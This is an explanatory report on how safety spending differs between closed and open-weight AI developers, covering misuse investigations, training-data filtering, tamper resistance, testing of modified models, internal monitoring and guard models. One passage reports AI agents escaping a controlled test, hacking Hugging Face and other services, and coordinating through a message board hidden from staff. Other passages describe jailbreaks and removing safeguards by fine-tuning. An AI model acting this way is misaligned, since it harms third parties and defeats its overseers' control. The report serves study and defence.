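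OpenAI reports on the operations it disrupts rather than what it spends in total. It disrupted and reported over 40 networks in the 20 months to October 2025, or about two a month, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). The networks' activities included scams, cyberattacks and covert propaganda.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably run from China, whose users had ChatGPT write comments and draw cartoons about American data centres and tariffs. OpenAI's investigators traced the output to posts on X, checked every account that had quoted a particular post, and compared images with those from a campaign they had exposed the year before. Most of the posts they found had drawn little or no response. An investigation can evidently take a lot of skilled work even when the campaign has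 achieved almost nothing, so neither the number of accounts nor the harm done reliably indicates how much the investigation cost.

Cases can also grow unexpectedly. In August 2026, an inquiry into AI-generated social media posts led OpenAI to a much larger Russian operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes it as built around a website with copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that favoured Russia. In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two more operations, one Russian and one Iranian. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the Russian one had set up a research centre whose local staff in Latin America apparently did not know whom they were working for. Anthropic's September report covers eight months and seven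 areas of harm. In one espionage case, its investigators identified more than 20 target organisations, including Ukrainian government bodies and drone makers. Neither company has published what an investigation costs.

OpenAI found it ironic that the operators in its June report had used an American model, because it had earlier described a Chinese strategy that favours Chinese open-weight models run locally. If the operators had followed that strategy, no developer would have seen their conversations or paid for an investigation. X or an outside researcher would have had to detect the campaign from the posts alone.

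### Safety spending or a cost of doing business

Some of this work mainly protects the company. *ChatGPT under attack?* (The News International, October 2026) reported that OpenAI had linked more than 15,000 accounts to an attempt to "distil" the model behind ChatGPT. Distillation means training another model on a model's answers to copy its abilities, so OpenAI was defending its product against imitators. Anthropic's misuse report lists distillation beside biological misuse and surveillance. The safety argument for including it is that the copy may lack the original's safeguards, but a company with no interest in safety would fight distillation just as hard.

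The law requires other safety work. In the United States, online services, including email providers and social networks, must report suspected child abuse material when they find it. Anthropic sent 15,079 such reports to the American clearing house for this material in the first half of 2026. Most came from software that compares the digital fingerprints of uploaded files with those of known images. In Europe, the Digital Services Act requires Anthropic to publish how it moderates content. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes automated detection and a way for users to report problems.

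Such costs arguably belong in a safety budget, even though any business that takes payments online has to deal with stolen cards, fake accounts and court orders. The work protects people whatever the developer's motive. Banks look for money laundering because the law requires it, and their checks still hinder criminals. One objection is that counting the expense as safety would reward a developer simply for having many customers.

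A more useful test of what counts as safety spending is who would suffer if the work stopped. A developer that stopped blocking stolen cards would soon lose money itself. If it switched off a classifier for biological weapons, it would save money, and the public would bear the added risk. Spending that a company could profitably stop, like the spending on this classifier, has the best claim to count as safety spending. Amodei writes that such classifiers cut into Anthropic's margins, that nothing requires companies to keep them, and that rivals could lower their costs by removing them. He fears a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company gains by dropping its classifiers whatever the others do, although everyone is worse off if they all drop them.

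Even with this test, some costs are hard to classify. A biological attack planned with Claude could ruin Anthropic, so the classifier protects the company as well as the public. The network of fake dating apps in Anthropic's September report defrauded people outside the company, but a service known for helping scammers would also lose legitimate customers. The same investigators and software may handle both card theft and espionage, in which case any division of their cost is partly a guess.

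The definition of safety spending can greatly change the total. Suppose a closed developer spends $100 million a year protecting its service, with $60 million going to legal compliance and preventing fraud and distillation, and $40 million to preventing dangerous misuse. Its safety budget would include $40 million of this if only the misuse work counts as safety, or $100 million if all of it does.

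## Safety work that open release leaves in place or makes more important

A developer that only publishes weights avoids the costs of policing a hosted service, but it still has safety work to do before release. Zhang argues that every step of it matters more for an open-weight model, because the developer cannot undo the release.

### The switch-off test

Casper and colleagues count a technical safeguard as specifically important for open-weight models only if developers can apply it to an open-weight release and users can't trivially switch it off. Filtering the training data qualifies because no setting restores knowledge that the model never learned, but an output classifier doesn't, since anyone who runs the model can leave the classifier out.

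Refusal training falls between these cases because every downloaded copy starts with it, but people with modest skills can remove it. Casper and colleagues leave ordinary refusal training off their list because it is not specific to open-weight models. It costs both kinds of developer about the same, and it still protects people who use the model as published.

A safeguard can be useful after open release without being permanent. Casper and colleagues think enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make removing them slow and expensive. They list five kinds of safety work: data filtering, tamper-resistant training, testing of deliberately modified models, staged release, and tracing of modified copies.

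### Filtering the training data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether removing text about dangerous biology from a model's training data keeps the model from learning about it. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. One was trained on unfiltered text. For the others, software searched every document for terms linked to biological threats and accepted about 92% of them without further checks.

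The researchers then tried a strict filter and a milder one. Both removed every flagged document from the main stage of training, or 8.4% of the total. In the shorter final stage, the strict filter again removed every flagged document, which was 9.4% of the documents there. The milder filter used a small classifier to review the flagged documents in that stage and restore the harmless ones, so it removed only 5%.

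To measure the effect of filtering, O'Brien and colleagues used questions about biology that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. Always choosing the longest answer would have scored 46% on the original multiple-choice test, so they dropped questions that other models could guess from the answers alone. They also used a harder format in which the model could not compare the possible answers. In that format the filtered models scored about as well as chance, and filtering did not reduce their knowledge of other subjects.

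The researchers next tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, using up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times better than models with safeguards added after training. Further training on unrelated text, which a business might do to adapt a model to its own documents, did not bring back the dangerous knowledge.

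The filter's classifier used 0.83% of the computation that went into training the model. The whole filtering run took a day and a half on 80 high-end chips, which would cost less than $9,000 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. Filtering should take a smaller share of computation for larger models, because filtering computation grows with the amount of text, while training computation also grows with the size of the model. For a model with 42 billion active weights, such as Muse Spark Open, the same filter would use about 0.14% of the training computation.

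A failed filter could cost far more, because a developer may discover the failure only at the end of a long training run. Casper and colleagues warn that the developer might then have to retrain the model from scratch. They also don't know whether larger models, which learn more from each document, need stricter filtering. O'Brien and colleagues tested small models that weren't meant to compete with the best of their size, so the results may not carry over to the most capable models.

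Filtering also has a weakness that more spending on filters would not fix. The filtered models could still use an answer when the researchers supplied a document containing it, and a model with a search tool might find such documents itself. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same tool could read the documents directly, so the model might add little. The model could still save a novice a lot of time.

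How well filtering works also depends on the subject. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering out a whole field of science builds a durable safeguard, but filtering out examples of a behaviour, such as toxic language, does not. Hacking is harder to filter because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Casper and O'Brien led the experiment and co-wrote this review, so its favourable assessment of filtering is not independent of the experiment.

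OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company reused filters from GPT-4o to remove hazardous material and cut several biology datasets by about half. The cut had little effect, since gpt-oss did about as well on biology questions as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way.

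This result is compatible with O'Brien and colleagues' success. They discarded all the flagged documents from the main training stage, whereas OpenAI left about half of the biology text in place, and a model can probably still learn the subject from that much text. The comparison with o4-mini also tested only the effect of halving the text, not the effect of the filters from GPT-4o. Both teams could truthfully report that they had filtered their biology data, and a budget would not show which team's model had learned less biology.

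### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers can also train a finished model in ways meant to make its safeguards harder to undo, but the results so far are poor. Researchers who propose such methods often report that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, but when other researchers attack the same kinds of models, the best safeguards last only several hundred training steps, according to Casper and colleagues. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Even thousands of steps may take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars, although finding suitable training material might be a bigger obstacle.

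This kind of training probably costs little in computing, since it adjusts a finished model instead of building one. The loss of quality could cost the developer much more if users prefer a rival's model.

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous subjects. The two worked about equally well against ordinary questioning. Unlike filtering, circuit breaking also stopped models from using dangerous documents supplied to them. But even harmless further training quickly undid circuit breaking, so a company could remove the safeguard by accident while adapting the model to its own work. The two methods together gave the best protection, but no combination withstood an attack that used both further training and supplied documents.

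The same researchers also tried to strengthen filtering by teaching models false information about biological threats. This did not convincingly improve on filtering alone, and training on the false documents often raised the models' scores on the dangerous-knowledge tests. Both the failed experiment and the successful one would be counted as safety spending in a budget.

Developers can also overestimate their safeguards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Zhipu, warns that common tests make safeguards look more durable than they are. It recommends that estimates of the remaining risk carry wider uncertainty for open-weight models than for closed ones.

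### Testing modified models before release

An ordinary risk test measures what a model does as published, but anyone who downloads the weights can modify the model. The test therefore gives only a lower limit on what a malicious user could make the model do. For this reason, Tse and colleagues call tests of maliciously modified versions a necessary step before an open-weight release. Closed developers also have some use for these tests, because customers may be able to fine-tune a hosted model and thieves might steal its weights.

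Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported tests of this kind before release. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical skill, good equipment and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They then trained modified versions of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking.

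They compared the results with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests, and the two models scored about the same on average. In hacking, every version of gpt-oss scored below o3, and no model completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints.

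OpenAI also checked whether gpt-oss would add to the capabilities of models people could already download. On most biology tests, another open-weight model scored at or near the level of the modified gpt-oss, though the modified gpt-oss scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1 on SecureBio's tests. Wallace and colleagues had not modified the rival models in the same way, so the comparison probably overstated what gpt-oss added. They concluded that the release might slightly increase biological risk. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that the model had not reached the High level.

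Safety tests delayed the release of OpenAI's open-weight model, which had been planned for mid-July 2025. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, announced that it needed more time for the tests. BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again* quotes his explanation that the weights "can't be pulled back" once they are out. OpenAI released the weights in early August, about three weeks late.

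OpenAI has not published what the tests cost. If it spent about as much on computing as it assumed the attacker would, the bill was $1 million or more. It also needed people who would not appear in a count of its safety staff. For one biology test, outside experts wrote up more than 100 laboratory procedures, and 12 scientists with doctorates answered the questions to provide a comparison with the models.

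The reassuring result applied to one model in 2025. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open-weight models might reach the High level if progress continued, and warned that a series of releases could add a lot of risk even if each added little. The best open-weight models have improved greatly since then, so their developers can't rely on the gpt-oss tests. The reliability of a good result also depends on whether the testers tried hard enough. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canadian legislators that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

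Other developers published less about their testing. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable tests. They may have run such tests privately, but outsiders had no evidence of it.

### Releasing a model in stages

In a staged release, a developer lets a small group use the model before publishing the weights. The group may find faults while the developer can still correct them, and defenders get time to prepare. Zhipu did this in August 2026 with GLM-5.3, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company held back the weights for two weeks of further testing and gave selected security partners access first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

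Zhipu also published a list of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source software projects, including parts of the Linux operating system. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* describes the list and quotes Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly delaying the release of weights for safety reasons. Concordia has ties to Zhipu, having since written its risk guide with the company.

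It is hard to tell how much the two weeks helped. The list averages nine flaws per project, and if most were still unfixed when the delay began, volunteers had little time to repair them. The restrictions also ended with the release, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes that arrangement as permanent.

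The main drawback of a staged release is the delay. Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the best closed models by 64 days when its weights came out, and waiting another two weeks would have widened the gap to 78 days. Some users would have chosen another model in the meantime. A company under commercial pressure may find this loss harder to accept than the salaries of a few testers.

Casper and colleagues also discuss technical options between open and closed release. A developer can give users part of a model and keep the rest on its own machines, but this slows every answer, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing part. A developer can also release the model in encrypted form and control which requests it can process. So far this is practical only for models with tens of millions of weights, thousands of times fewer than the largest open-weight models have.

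An open-weight developer may also spend money on defences outside its own model. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes the company's plans to support defenders and work with safety researchers alongside staged releases. The company is also studying whether it can separate dangerous abilities from general intelligence. If that worked, a developer could publish a capable model without those abilities.

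### Tracing modified copies

After release, a developer can try to trace where its model has gone and how people have changed it. One method is a watermark, a hidden signature that identifies the model. Some watermarks depend on the software that turns the model's calculations into text, and these fail the switch-off test because users can replace that software. Others are part of the weights and harder to remove, though Casper and colleagues report that developers still struggle to make them both durable and hard to notice.

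Researchers can also compare two sets of weights and estimate whether one model descends from the other. This could help a developer enforce its licence, or help a site such as Hugging Face find altered versions of a model it has banned. The method works only on weights that the researchers can obtain. Özcan and colleagues count hundreds of public versions of gpt-oss with the safeguards removed, but a criminal group has no reason to publish its own version.

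A third approach uses cryptographic records to prove how a developer trained a model. A hospital could then check that the model it downloaded had gone through the safety training its supplier described, and that nobody had tampered with it on the way.

Tse and colleagues judge that people can, with some effort, defeat both watermarks and the methods for tracing a model's ancestry, but that these still make anonymous misuse harder. Tracing cannot stop anyone from using a copy, but it probably costs much less than policing a large hosted service, since a few researchers can study public copies without watching every user. Casper and colleagues give no costs for any of these methods.

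### Watching models during training and testing

Internal monitoring covers the developer's own models, including models that no customer has ever used, so it differs from the abuse monitoring that open-weight developers avoid.

OpenAI expanded its monitoring system in 2026 after a serious accident. AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a command line, broke out of a controlled test and hacked into Hugging Face and four other services. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents had worked together for months beforehand and left each other notes on a message board that OpenAI's staff did not know about. Before the accident, OpenAI closely monitored only the work it considered riskiest.

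OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new system, in which small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators. These examine the model's tool use, its written reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to stop the activity.

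The system covers all testing and reinforcement learning that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, a more capable model, OpenAI also monitors all other uses that involve tools. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and the training strengthens whatever led to good results. Producing those attempts is inference, so a training run can use a lot of inference even if the model has no customers.

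OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the inference it covers, though the figure varies widely between tasks. Monitoring's share of the company's total computing is much smaller. If a developer spent $1 billion on computing and $200 million of that went to monitored inference, monitoring would add $40 million, or 4% of the total. The 20% figure is far higher than the roughly 1% that Anthropic estimated for its newest customer classifiers, probably because monitoring involves following long sequences of actions.

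Publishing the weights would not remove the cost of monitoring agents, because an agent can break out of a test whatever its developer later does with the model. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their guide for open-weight models because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. An open-weight developer that trains equally capable agents therefore needs much the same monitoring. After publishing the weights, it also needs to monitor its own staff's use of the model, although other people become responsible for their own copies.

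The cost of monitoring depends on how much the developer trains and tests, so it could be considerable even for a company with few customers. MiniMax spent $142 million on research and development computing in the first nine months of 2025. If a company with that bill trained models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, and a quarter of the bill was for inference that needed monitoring, the monitoring would cost about $7 million at OpenAI's rate. That is 15% of what MiniMax spent on staff in the same period. Open-weight models are three to seven months behind closed ones, so the leading open-weight developers have probably reached that level or soon will.

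An OpenAI spokesperson described the 20% as an internal research cost, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. A company's accounts would probably include it in research and development without listing it separately. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an interview in MIT Technology Review, reports a larger shift by September. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the company now monitored all training runs and had moved 5–10% of its computing resources from training toward safety. At a company with Anthropic's computing bill, 5% would be $940 million over nine months.

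The Hugging Face breach also gives a rough idea of what an accident costs. Forlini reports that experts told Fortune the computing OpenAI used to investigate it probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. If monitoring costs 20% as much as the inference it covers, the same money would pay for monitoring $20 million to $75 million of inference. The estimate leaves out staff time, repairs, the victims' costs and OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold when that pause ended.

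An investigation like this raises a developer's safety spending because of an accident. A rival that monitored its agents properly and avoided the accident would have spent less on investigations and could look less committed to safety. An open-weight developer could have the same kind of accident, since this one took place during testing and had nothing to do with how OpenAI planned to release the models.

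### Safety functions under open release

The table compares a developer that only publishes weights with one that only runs a hosted service. "Removed" means the developer no longer does the work for downloaded copies, although whoever runs a copy may still need to do it.

| Safety function | Effect of open release | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse monitoring and customer checks | Removed | The developer cannot see who uses a copy or what for |
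| Account enforcement and appeals | Removed | Users of downloaded copies need no account |
| Running output classifiers | Removed | Whoever runs a copy decides whether to use one |
| Incident response for users | Removed | The developer can publish a correction but cannot install it |
| Guarding the weights after release | Removed | Anyone can already download them |
| Guarding the weights before release | Unchanged | A thief could bypass the tests and the release decision |
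| Alignment research | Unchanged | Both kinds of developer need models that pursue the intended aims |
| Refusal training | Unchanged | It costs about the same and protects until someone tampers with the model |
| Risk testing of the model as published | Unchanged | Both kinds of developer need to know what the model can do |
| Internal monitoring | Unchanged | The danger arises during training, testing and staff use |
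| Investigating accidents in training and testing | Unchanged | An agent can cause harm before any release |
| Data filtering | More important | It limits what a model knows even after someone removes its refusals |
| Tamper-resistant training | More important | Users can alter the weights directly |
| Testing of modified models | More important | Tests of the published version miss what altered copies can do |
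| Staged release and the release decision | More important | The developer cannot recall the weights |
| Tracing of modified copies | More important | The developer has no usage records to consult |
| Support for outside defenders | More important | The developer cannot block attacks that use downloaded copies |

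## When an open model is also hosted, and who pays for its safety

DeepSeek, Zhipu, Alibaba, MiniMax and Mistral publish weights and also host models they have published. Open release therefore frees them from serving-stage costs only for copies that other people run.

### Filters and bans on the developers' own services

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on a reasoning model that anyone can download, describes the filter on the company's own service. After each exchange, software checks the user's question against a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation to a second model, DeepSeek-V3, along with eleven safety standards. The service can then withdraw the answer, although the user may already have read it. The keyword search costs almost nothing, and the more expensive review covers only the conversations that match.

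DeepSeek tested the model with and without this filter on 1,120 risky questions, half in Chinese and half in English. It then repeated the test with jailbreak instructions added to the questions. An OpenAI model judged the answers.

| DeepSeek-R1 | Unsafe answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Plain questions, model alone | 25.2% | 5.6% |
| Plain questions, with the filter | 8.5% | 27.3% |
| Jailbreaks, model alone | 85.9% | 1.9% |
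| Jailbreaks, with the filter | 4.3% | 87.3% |

Under jailbreaks, the filter cut unsafe answers to a twentieth. On plain questions, it also lowered the share of answers that were safe and relevant from 69% to 64%. All the questions were risky, so these rates don't predict what happens in everyday use. The figures are from early 2025, and "unsafe" covered prejudice and bad ethical advice as well as crime. But they show how much of the protection on DeepSeek's service was outside the weights. Anyone who downloaded R1 and ran it without a filter didn't have that protection.

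DeepSeek's terms of use for its apps and API (DeepSeek, 2026) allow it to review users' behaviour by technical means and filter for risks. It can also warn users, restrict or close their accounts, stop them from registering again, and report suspected crimes to the authorities. The terms don't show how often the company uses these powers.

MiniMax has many more users to moderate than its reputation as an open-weight developer might suggest. Its December 2025 stock exchange filing reported an average of 27.6 million monthly users over nine months, about 20 million of them on Talkie and its Chinese version, Xingye, where people chat with virtual characters. Epoch AI put the company's inference bill for the same period at $38 million, which is at most 15 cents per user per month. At that rate, a single $5 human review would cost more than MiniMax spends on computing for one user in two and a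 half years, so the company has to leave nearly all its moderation to software.

A developer that hosts its models may not pay for every possible control. MiniMax also sells access to its models through an API, which 132,000 customers had used by September 2025. It asked them only for basic contact details, such as an email address, and said it could not reliably tell companies from individual developers. Checking who these customers were would have cost more.

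Zhipu's staged release of GLM-5.3 shows that a model can have a closed model's cost structure first and an open model's later. According to Tse and colleagues, Zhipu gave security partners early access, then offered the model through an API, and then released the weights. Until the weights came out, GLM-5.3 was in effect a closed model, and Zhipu could monitor everyone who used it.

### What Chinese law requires of a host

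In China, the law requires companies to moderate the AI services they offer to the public. The main rules, the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), make a provider responsible for the content its model generates, as if the provider had produced it. A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, retrain the model and report to the authorities. It must also act against users who break the law and handle complaints from the public. Services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people also need a security assessment. An earlier draft would have required one for every public service, according to the Library of Congress (2023).

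The measures cover services built on open and closed models alike, including those offered through a programming interface. They exempt companies and institutes that develop AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The measures would therefore seem to place all of these duties, and the cost of meeting them, on a company that downloads a model's weights and opens a chatbot to the Chinese public, rather than on a developer that only publishes the weights.

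*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025) is a Chinese national standard that took effect in November 2025. DeepSeek, Alibaba's cloud company and MiniMax helped draft it. Under it, providers should screen what users type, suspend those who repeatedly enter illegal material, and employ monitoring staff in proportion to the size of the service. The standard's reference methods call for a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, and at least 2,000 test questions, updated monthly. A provider that puts a model on users' own devices should include a module that checks the output there and updates its keywords whenever the device goes online.

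A company that follows the standard will have moderators, software and test questions that could all count as safety spending, but much of that spending may have little to do with catastrophic misuse. The standard lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "socialist core values", such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system. None of the 31 mentions biological weapons, chemical weapons or cyberattacks, though broad entries such as the promotion of terrorism could partly cover them. The keyword library has to cover only the 17 risks in the groups on socialist values and discrimination, so a provider could apparently meet that requirement without listing any pathogens.

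CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes in its translation of an earlier draft, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, that some of the risks, such as leaks of personal data, are widely recognised abroad. Others, such as how to answer questions about China's political system, are specific to the country's censored internet. In its translation of the final version, CSET adds that it is unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter requirements while Chinese companies compete so fiercely.

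Safety tests can have the same political content. One question in *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) was about sovereignty over Ren'ai Reef, which both China and the Philippines claim. DeepSeek-V3 chose an answer the evaluators considered wrong, which they counted as a failure to identify risky content. R1 avoided choosing, which they counted as safe. Graham Webster of Stanford University thinks China's rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse of hacking or biology, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

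The same filter can still serve both purposes. DeepSeek's standards for its reviewing model include compliance with local policies and also forbid advice on weapons, controlled biochemicals and hacking. Adding a line to the instructions of a filter that is already running costs almost nothing. Recognising a disguised question about dangerous biology is harder and may require specialists and separate tests. A company with 500 moderators, ten of whom handle weapons and hacking, could include all 500 in its safety headcount or only those ten.

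Political moderation also largely protects the company itself. If a provider refuses to correct violations, the authorities can order it to suspend its service, so a company that stopped moderating could lose its Chinese business. Political moderation, like blocking stolen cards, is therefore harder to justify counting as safety spending than a biological-weapons classifier.

### Who pays for a downloaded copy

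When a developer doesn't have to protect a downloaded copy of its model, the safety work may no longer be needed, someone else may pay for it, or it may not get done and people may be harmed.

An open-weight developer can avoid the cost of fighting distillation. DeepSeek's terms expressly allow customers to train other models on its models' answers. Anyone can download the weights of its published models, so the company has little reason to pay investigators to stop imitators. No other company has to take over this work, and the public loses little without it, because someone who wants a version of R1 without safeguards can alter the weights directly.

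When another company hosts an open model, that company often pays to filter the model's answers. DeepSeek recommends that anyone who builds a service on R1 add a filter similar to its own. To do this, a bank that runs R1 as a customer chatbot would have to write a keyword list, run a second model to review the matches, and find staff to deal with complaints. If 5% of conversations go to review and each review costs as much as an answer, the filter adds about 5% to the bank's computing bill. DeepSeek pays none of this, and the bank will probably record it as a customer service cost.

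Safeguards can also cost more in total when hosts pay for them instead of the developer. A closed developer builds its safeguards once for all its customers, whereas each company that hosts an open-weight model may have to build its own. If that fixed cost is $2 million a year and twenty hosts each pay it, they spend $40 million on work that a single closed developer could have done for $2 million. Cloud companies are well placed to do this work because customers' requests pass through their machines, but they may be reluctant to pay for it when a rival can offer the same model more cheaply without filters. Zhipu's listed company, Knowledge Atlas Technology, announced in *Launch of GLM-5.2* that it would release the model under the MIT licence, which lets anyone host a model commercially without paying its developer. Zhipu therefore receives no money from such a host and does not contribute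 to the cost of its safeguards.

Sites such as Hugging Face, which distribute the weights, take on other costs. Tse and colleagues expect customer checks and usage monitoring to shift to these sites and to the companies that run the models. A site can see who downloads a model but not what they do with it. It also has to look for altered versions, because the restrictions on a model's use often disappear when someone uploads a modified copy. A business that modifies a model may also take on legal duties. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, it becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Tse and colleagues consider responsibility unsettled when someone modifies a model for harmful purposes.

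Fraud is one example of how safety work that nobody pays for can lead to harm. Suppose a criminal runs an open-weight model on a private computer to write messages for a romance scam. On a hosted service, a filter might have blocked the messages, or an investigator might have noticed the pattern and closed the account. Nobody does this work for the private copy, and if the scam succeeds, the victim loses the money. The victim's bank may refund part of it, and the police may spend weeks on the case. A hosted service can also mark its output as AI-generated, but users can remove such marking from a downloaded model, which leaves social media platforms and fact-checkers with more work.

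The harm can be much larger or smaller than the amount saved. Skipping a $5 review might cost a victim $20,000, or it might cost nobody anything if the user was writing a crime novel. Some scams would have got past a hosted service's filter, so the missing safety work doesn't account for all the losses from downloaded models. No developer's budget includes these losses, and the victims usually can't know which model wrote the messages.

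### Guard models

A developer can cover part of the safety cost of downloaded copies by publishing a guard model, a ready-made classifier that others can run beside the main model. In August 2026 Mistral published Shieldstral, which classifies text and images. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) describes the work the company paid for. Staff converted safety datasets with conflicting labels into one format and had a language model rewrite harmless texts so that each broke one rule but not a very similar one, which trained Shieldstral to tell the rules apart. According to Mistral, Shieldstral matches or outperforms open guard models up to seven times its size.

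Whoever uses Shieldstral pays to run it. Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral* explains that the company doesn't offer it as a hosted service. An operator downloads it, supplies the hardware and writes each rule as a yes-or-no question. Shieldstral returns a score between 0 and 1, and the operator sets the limit for blocking. In one of Mistral's examples, a request on a children's learning site for a scary story about monsters that eat people scores 0.531. The default limit of 0.5 would block it, but a limit of 0.7 would let it through.

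The hardware is cheap. A single graphics chip with 16 gigabytes of memory is enough, and it would cost about $4,400 a year at an assumed rent of 50 cents an hour. For a large service, the added computation matters more. Shieldstral has 3 billion weights and DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion at each step, so checking a whole conversation against one rule could add up to about 8%. Mistral suggests a separate check for each rule when an operator wants detailed results, and three rules would add about 24%, roughly the overhead of Anthropic's 2025 classifiers. Combining the rules in one question saves money, but the operator then learns less about which rule the content broke.

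Alibaba's guard model also leaves the decision to the operator. One version, described in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), labels each token safe, unsafe or potentially controversial as the main model generates it. It can therefore catch a harmful answer partway through, whereas DeepSeek's filter reviewed the exchange afterwards. But the operator's own software has to interrupt the conversation, and the operator has to decide what to do about controversial material.

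Publishing a guard model is safety spending by the developer, but the guard protects people only when someone turns it on. Tse and colleagues expect guards to help prevent accidental misuse, deter unsophisticated attackers and give businesses a starting point for their own safeguards. Mistral's cost of building Shieldstral is the same however many companies run it. A guard may also protect users of another developer's model. If the bank put Shieldstral in front of DeepSeek-R1, Mistral would have paid to build the safeguard, the bank would pay to run it, and DeepSeek would have spent nothing on it.

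## Whether a small safety staff shows underinvestment

People who accuse a developer of underinvesting in safety may mean that it spends less than a rival or less than the risk of its release warrants. Spending less than the risk warrants is always a fault, but spending less than a rival may not be, since the rival may do different work or waste its money.

A headcount directly shows only whether a developer employs more or fewer safety staff than a rival, provided both are counted the same way. If one developer has 200 safety staff and another has 30, whether 30 is too few depends on how dangerous the second developer's models are and how much of that danger 30 people can remove. If its models are much less dangerous than the first developer's, the smaller staff may be adequate even when the larger one is not.

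There is no established figure for how much a developer should spend on safety. Özcan and colleagues found that safety practices vary widely among open-weight developers, with no common standard for deciding when or how to release an advanced model openly. Anyone who claims that a developer spends less than the risk warrants is therefore relying on their own estimate of the risk.

### The cost-structure argument

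Someone defending the developer with 30 staff could argue in three steps:

1. A closed developer's safety total includes serving-stage work, such as abuse monitoring and account enforcement.
2. Open release removes that work for the developer.
3. So if both developers put equal effort into everything else, the open-weight developer will have the smaller total.

The companies that defended open weights in a joint letter in July 2026 did not use this argument. Mistral came closest that month when it complained that a safety ranking penalised open-source efforts, but it was objecting to grades rather than discussing staff.

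A formula shows how much of a gap the argument can explain:

G = (P₁ − P₂) + aS

Different cost structures can explain the gap between the two developers' safety headcounts only to the extent that the count includes the closed developer's abuse-handling staff. Suppose the closed developer has 200 people, with 80 on safety work that both kinds of release need and 120 on abuse handling, while the open-weight developer has 30 people, all on the shared work. The gap is 170, and the difference in cost structure explains 120 of it. If the count had left out abuse-handling staff, it would show 80 people against 30, and the difference in cost structure would explain none of that gap.

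Olson's Bloomberg count may be of this narrower kind. Anthropic credits a dedicated Threat Intelligence team with the investigations in its September misuse report, and her total may or may not include that team. She counted two or three safety staff at xAI, even though the company runs the public chatbot Grok. Either she left out the people who handle abuse, or xAI had almost nobody doing that work.

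A closed developer can leave serving-stage safety work undone, in which case its total safety spending includes no such cost to subtract. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which ranks nine developers, cites a Bloomberg report that Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour over a 24-hour period in January 2026.

The first step of the cost-structure argument is also weaker for staff than for money, because software does much of the serving-stage work. Cost structure should therefore explain more of a spending gap than of a staffing gap.

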